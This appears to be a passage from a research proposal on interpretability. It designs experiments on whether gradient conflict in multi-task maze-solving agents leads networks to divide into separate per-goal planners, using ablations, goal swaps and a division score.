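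An experimenter could raise or lower gradient conflict by changing the output layers' random starting weights. In the earlier three-weight network, each task's gradient on the shared weight $w$ was $(vw - 1)v$, where $v$ is that task's output weight. If $w$ starts at 0.5 and both output weights start at 1, both gradients are −0.5 and the tasks do not conflict. If one output weight starts at −1 instead, that task's gradient is 1.5 and the tasks conflict.

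In the low-conflict group, then, all six output layers would start as copies of one another. In the high-conflict group, three of them would start with every sign reversed, which leaves each layer just as random as before. The researchers would have to confirm that measured conflict really differed, and for how long. (A more obvious method is to add a term to the loss that rewards conflict. But gradients can conflict only on shared weights, so this would also reward sharing and bias the result.)

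The starting weights might affect structure in ways that don't involve conflict. A third group could therefore start like the high-conflict group but train with gradient surgery, and a fourth could receive the same rescaling of gradients at the wrong steps. If conflict causes division, surgery should reduce division and the mistimed rescaling should not.

All the networks should be wide enough to hold six separate agents, so that a lack of room doesn't prevent division. To equalize performance, the researchers would compare agents once each solved 95% of mazes for every goal, and score ablations only on mazes that all the intact agents solve. They should repeat the comparison after equal amounts of training, in case one group needed longer to reach 95%.

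Researchers would then find the units that plan routes for one goal by comparing their activity in pairs of mazes that differ only in the target's position. A wall detector is equally active in both mazes, so it scores zero. The search should cover only the stages after the network has located the target. Otherwise, units that recognize one kind of object would make a shared planner look divided.

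A cross-goal ablation disables the planning units for one goal while the agent pursues another. A goal swap replaces the internal position of the current target with that of a different object, including the two kinds that were never goals. Neither test is sufficient alone, as the cheese network illustrates, but together they separate four cases:

| | Agent goes to the swapped-in object | Swap fails |
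|---|---|---|
| Ablation harms all goals | One planner for all goals | Shared machinery that may not be a planner |
| Ablation harms mainly one goal | A separate planner for each goal | Separate habits |

A failed swap could also mean that the researchers missed part of the target's representation. They could check for this by moving the real object, copying its new position into the same units, and seeing whether this has the expected effect.

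The degree of division could be a single number,

$$S = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{own}}},$$

where $D_{\text{own}}$ is the loss of performance on the goal whose units are disabled and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss on the other goals. It is 0 if all goals suffer equally and 1 if only one does. Using the average losses within and between domains in the same way, Han and colleagues' language models would score about 0.90.

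The divided-network view would gain strong support if $S$ were higher in the high-conflict group, gradient surgery lowered it again, and division appeared in the weights where conflict had been greatest. In a divided network, swapping goals should redirect only the current goal's planner, or fail altogether.

If conflict describes only the path of learning, $S$ and the swap results should be about the same in all four groups, despite a large difference in measured conflict. A null result is convincing only with enough runs. Each group would need about 16 agents to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical spread between random seeds.

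On the developmental view, some individual agents would end up more divided than others even within a group, and records from the middle of training, such as the local learning coefficients of different units, should predict which ones. Those records would have to predict $S$ better than gradient conflict does. They would also have to improve on predictions from the same measurements taken at the end of training, since otherwise the network's history would add no information to its final state. This result is compatible with equal averages in the four groups, so the experiment could support both the second and third views.

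The high-conflict agents might also be less divided than the others. That would be stronger evidence against the divided-network view than finding no difference, and would suggest that training resolved the conflict by building shared parts that take the goal as an input.
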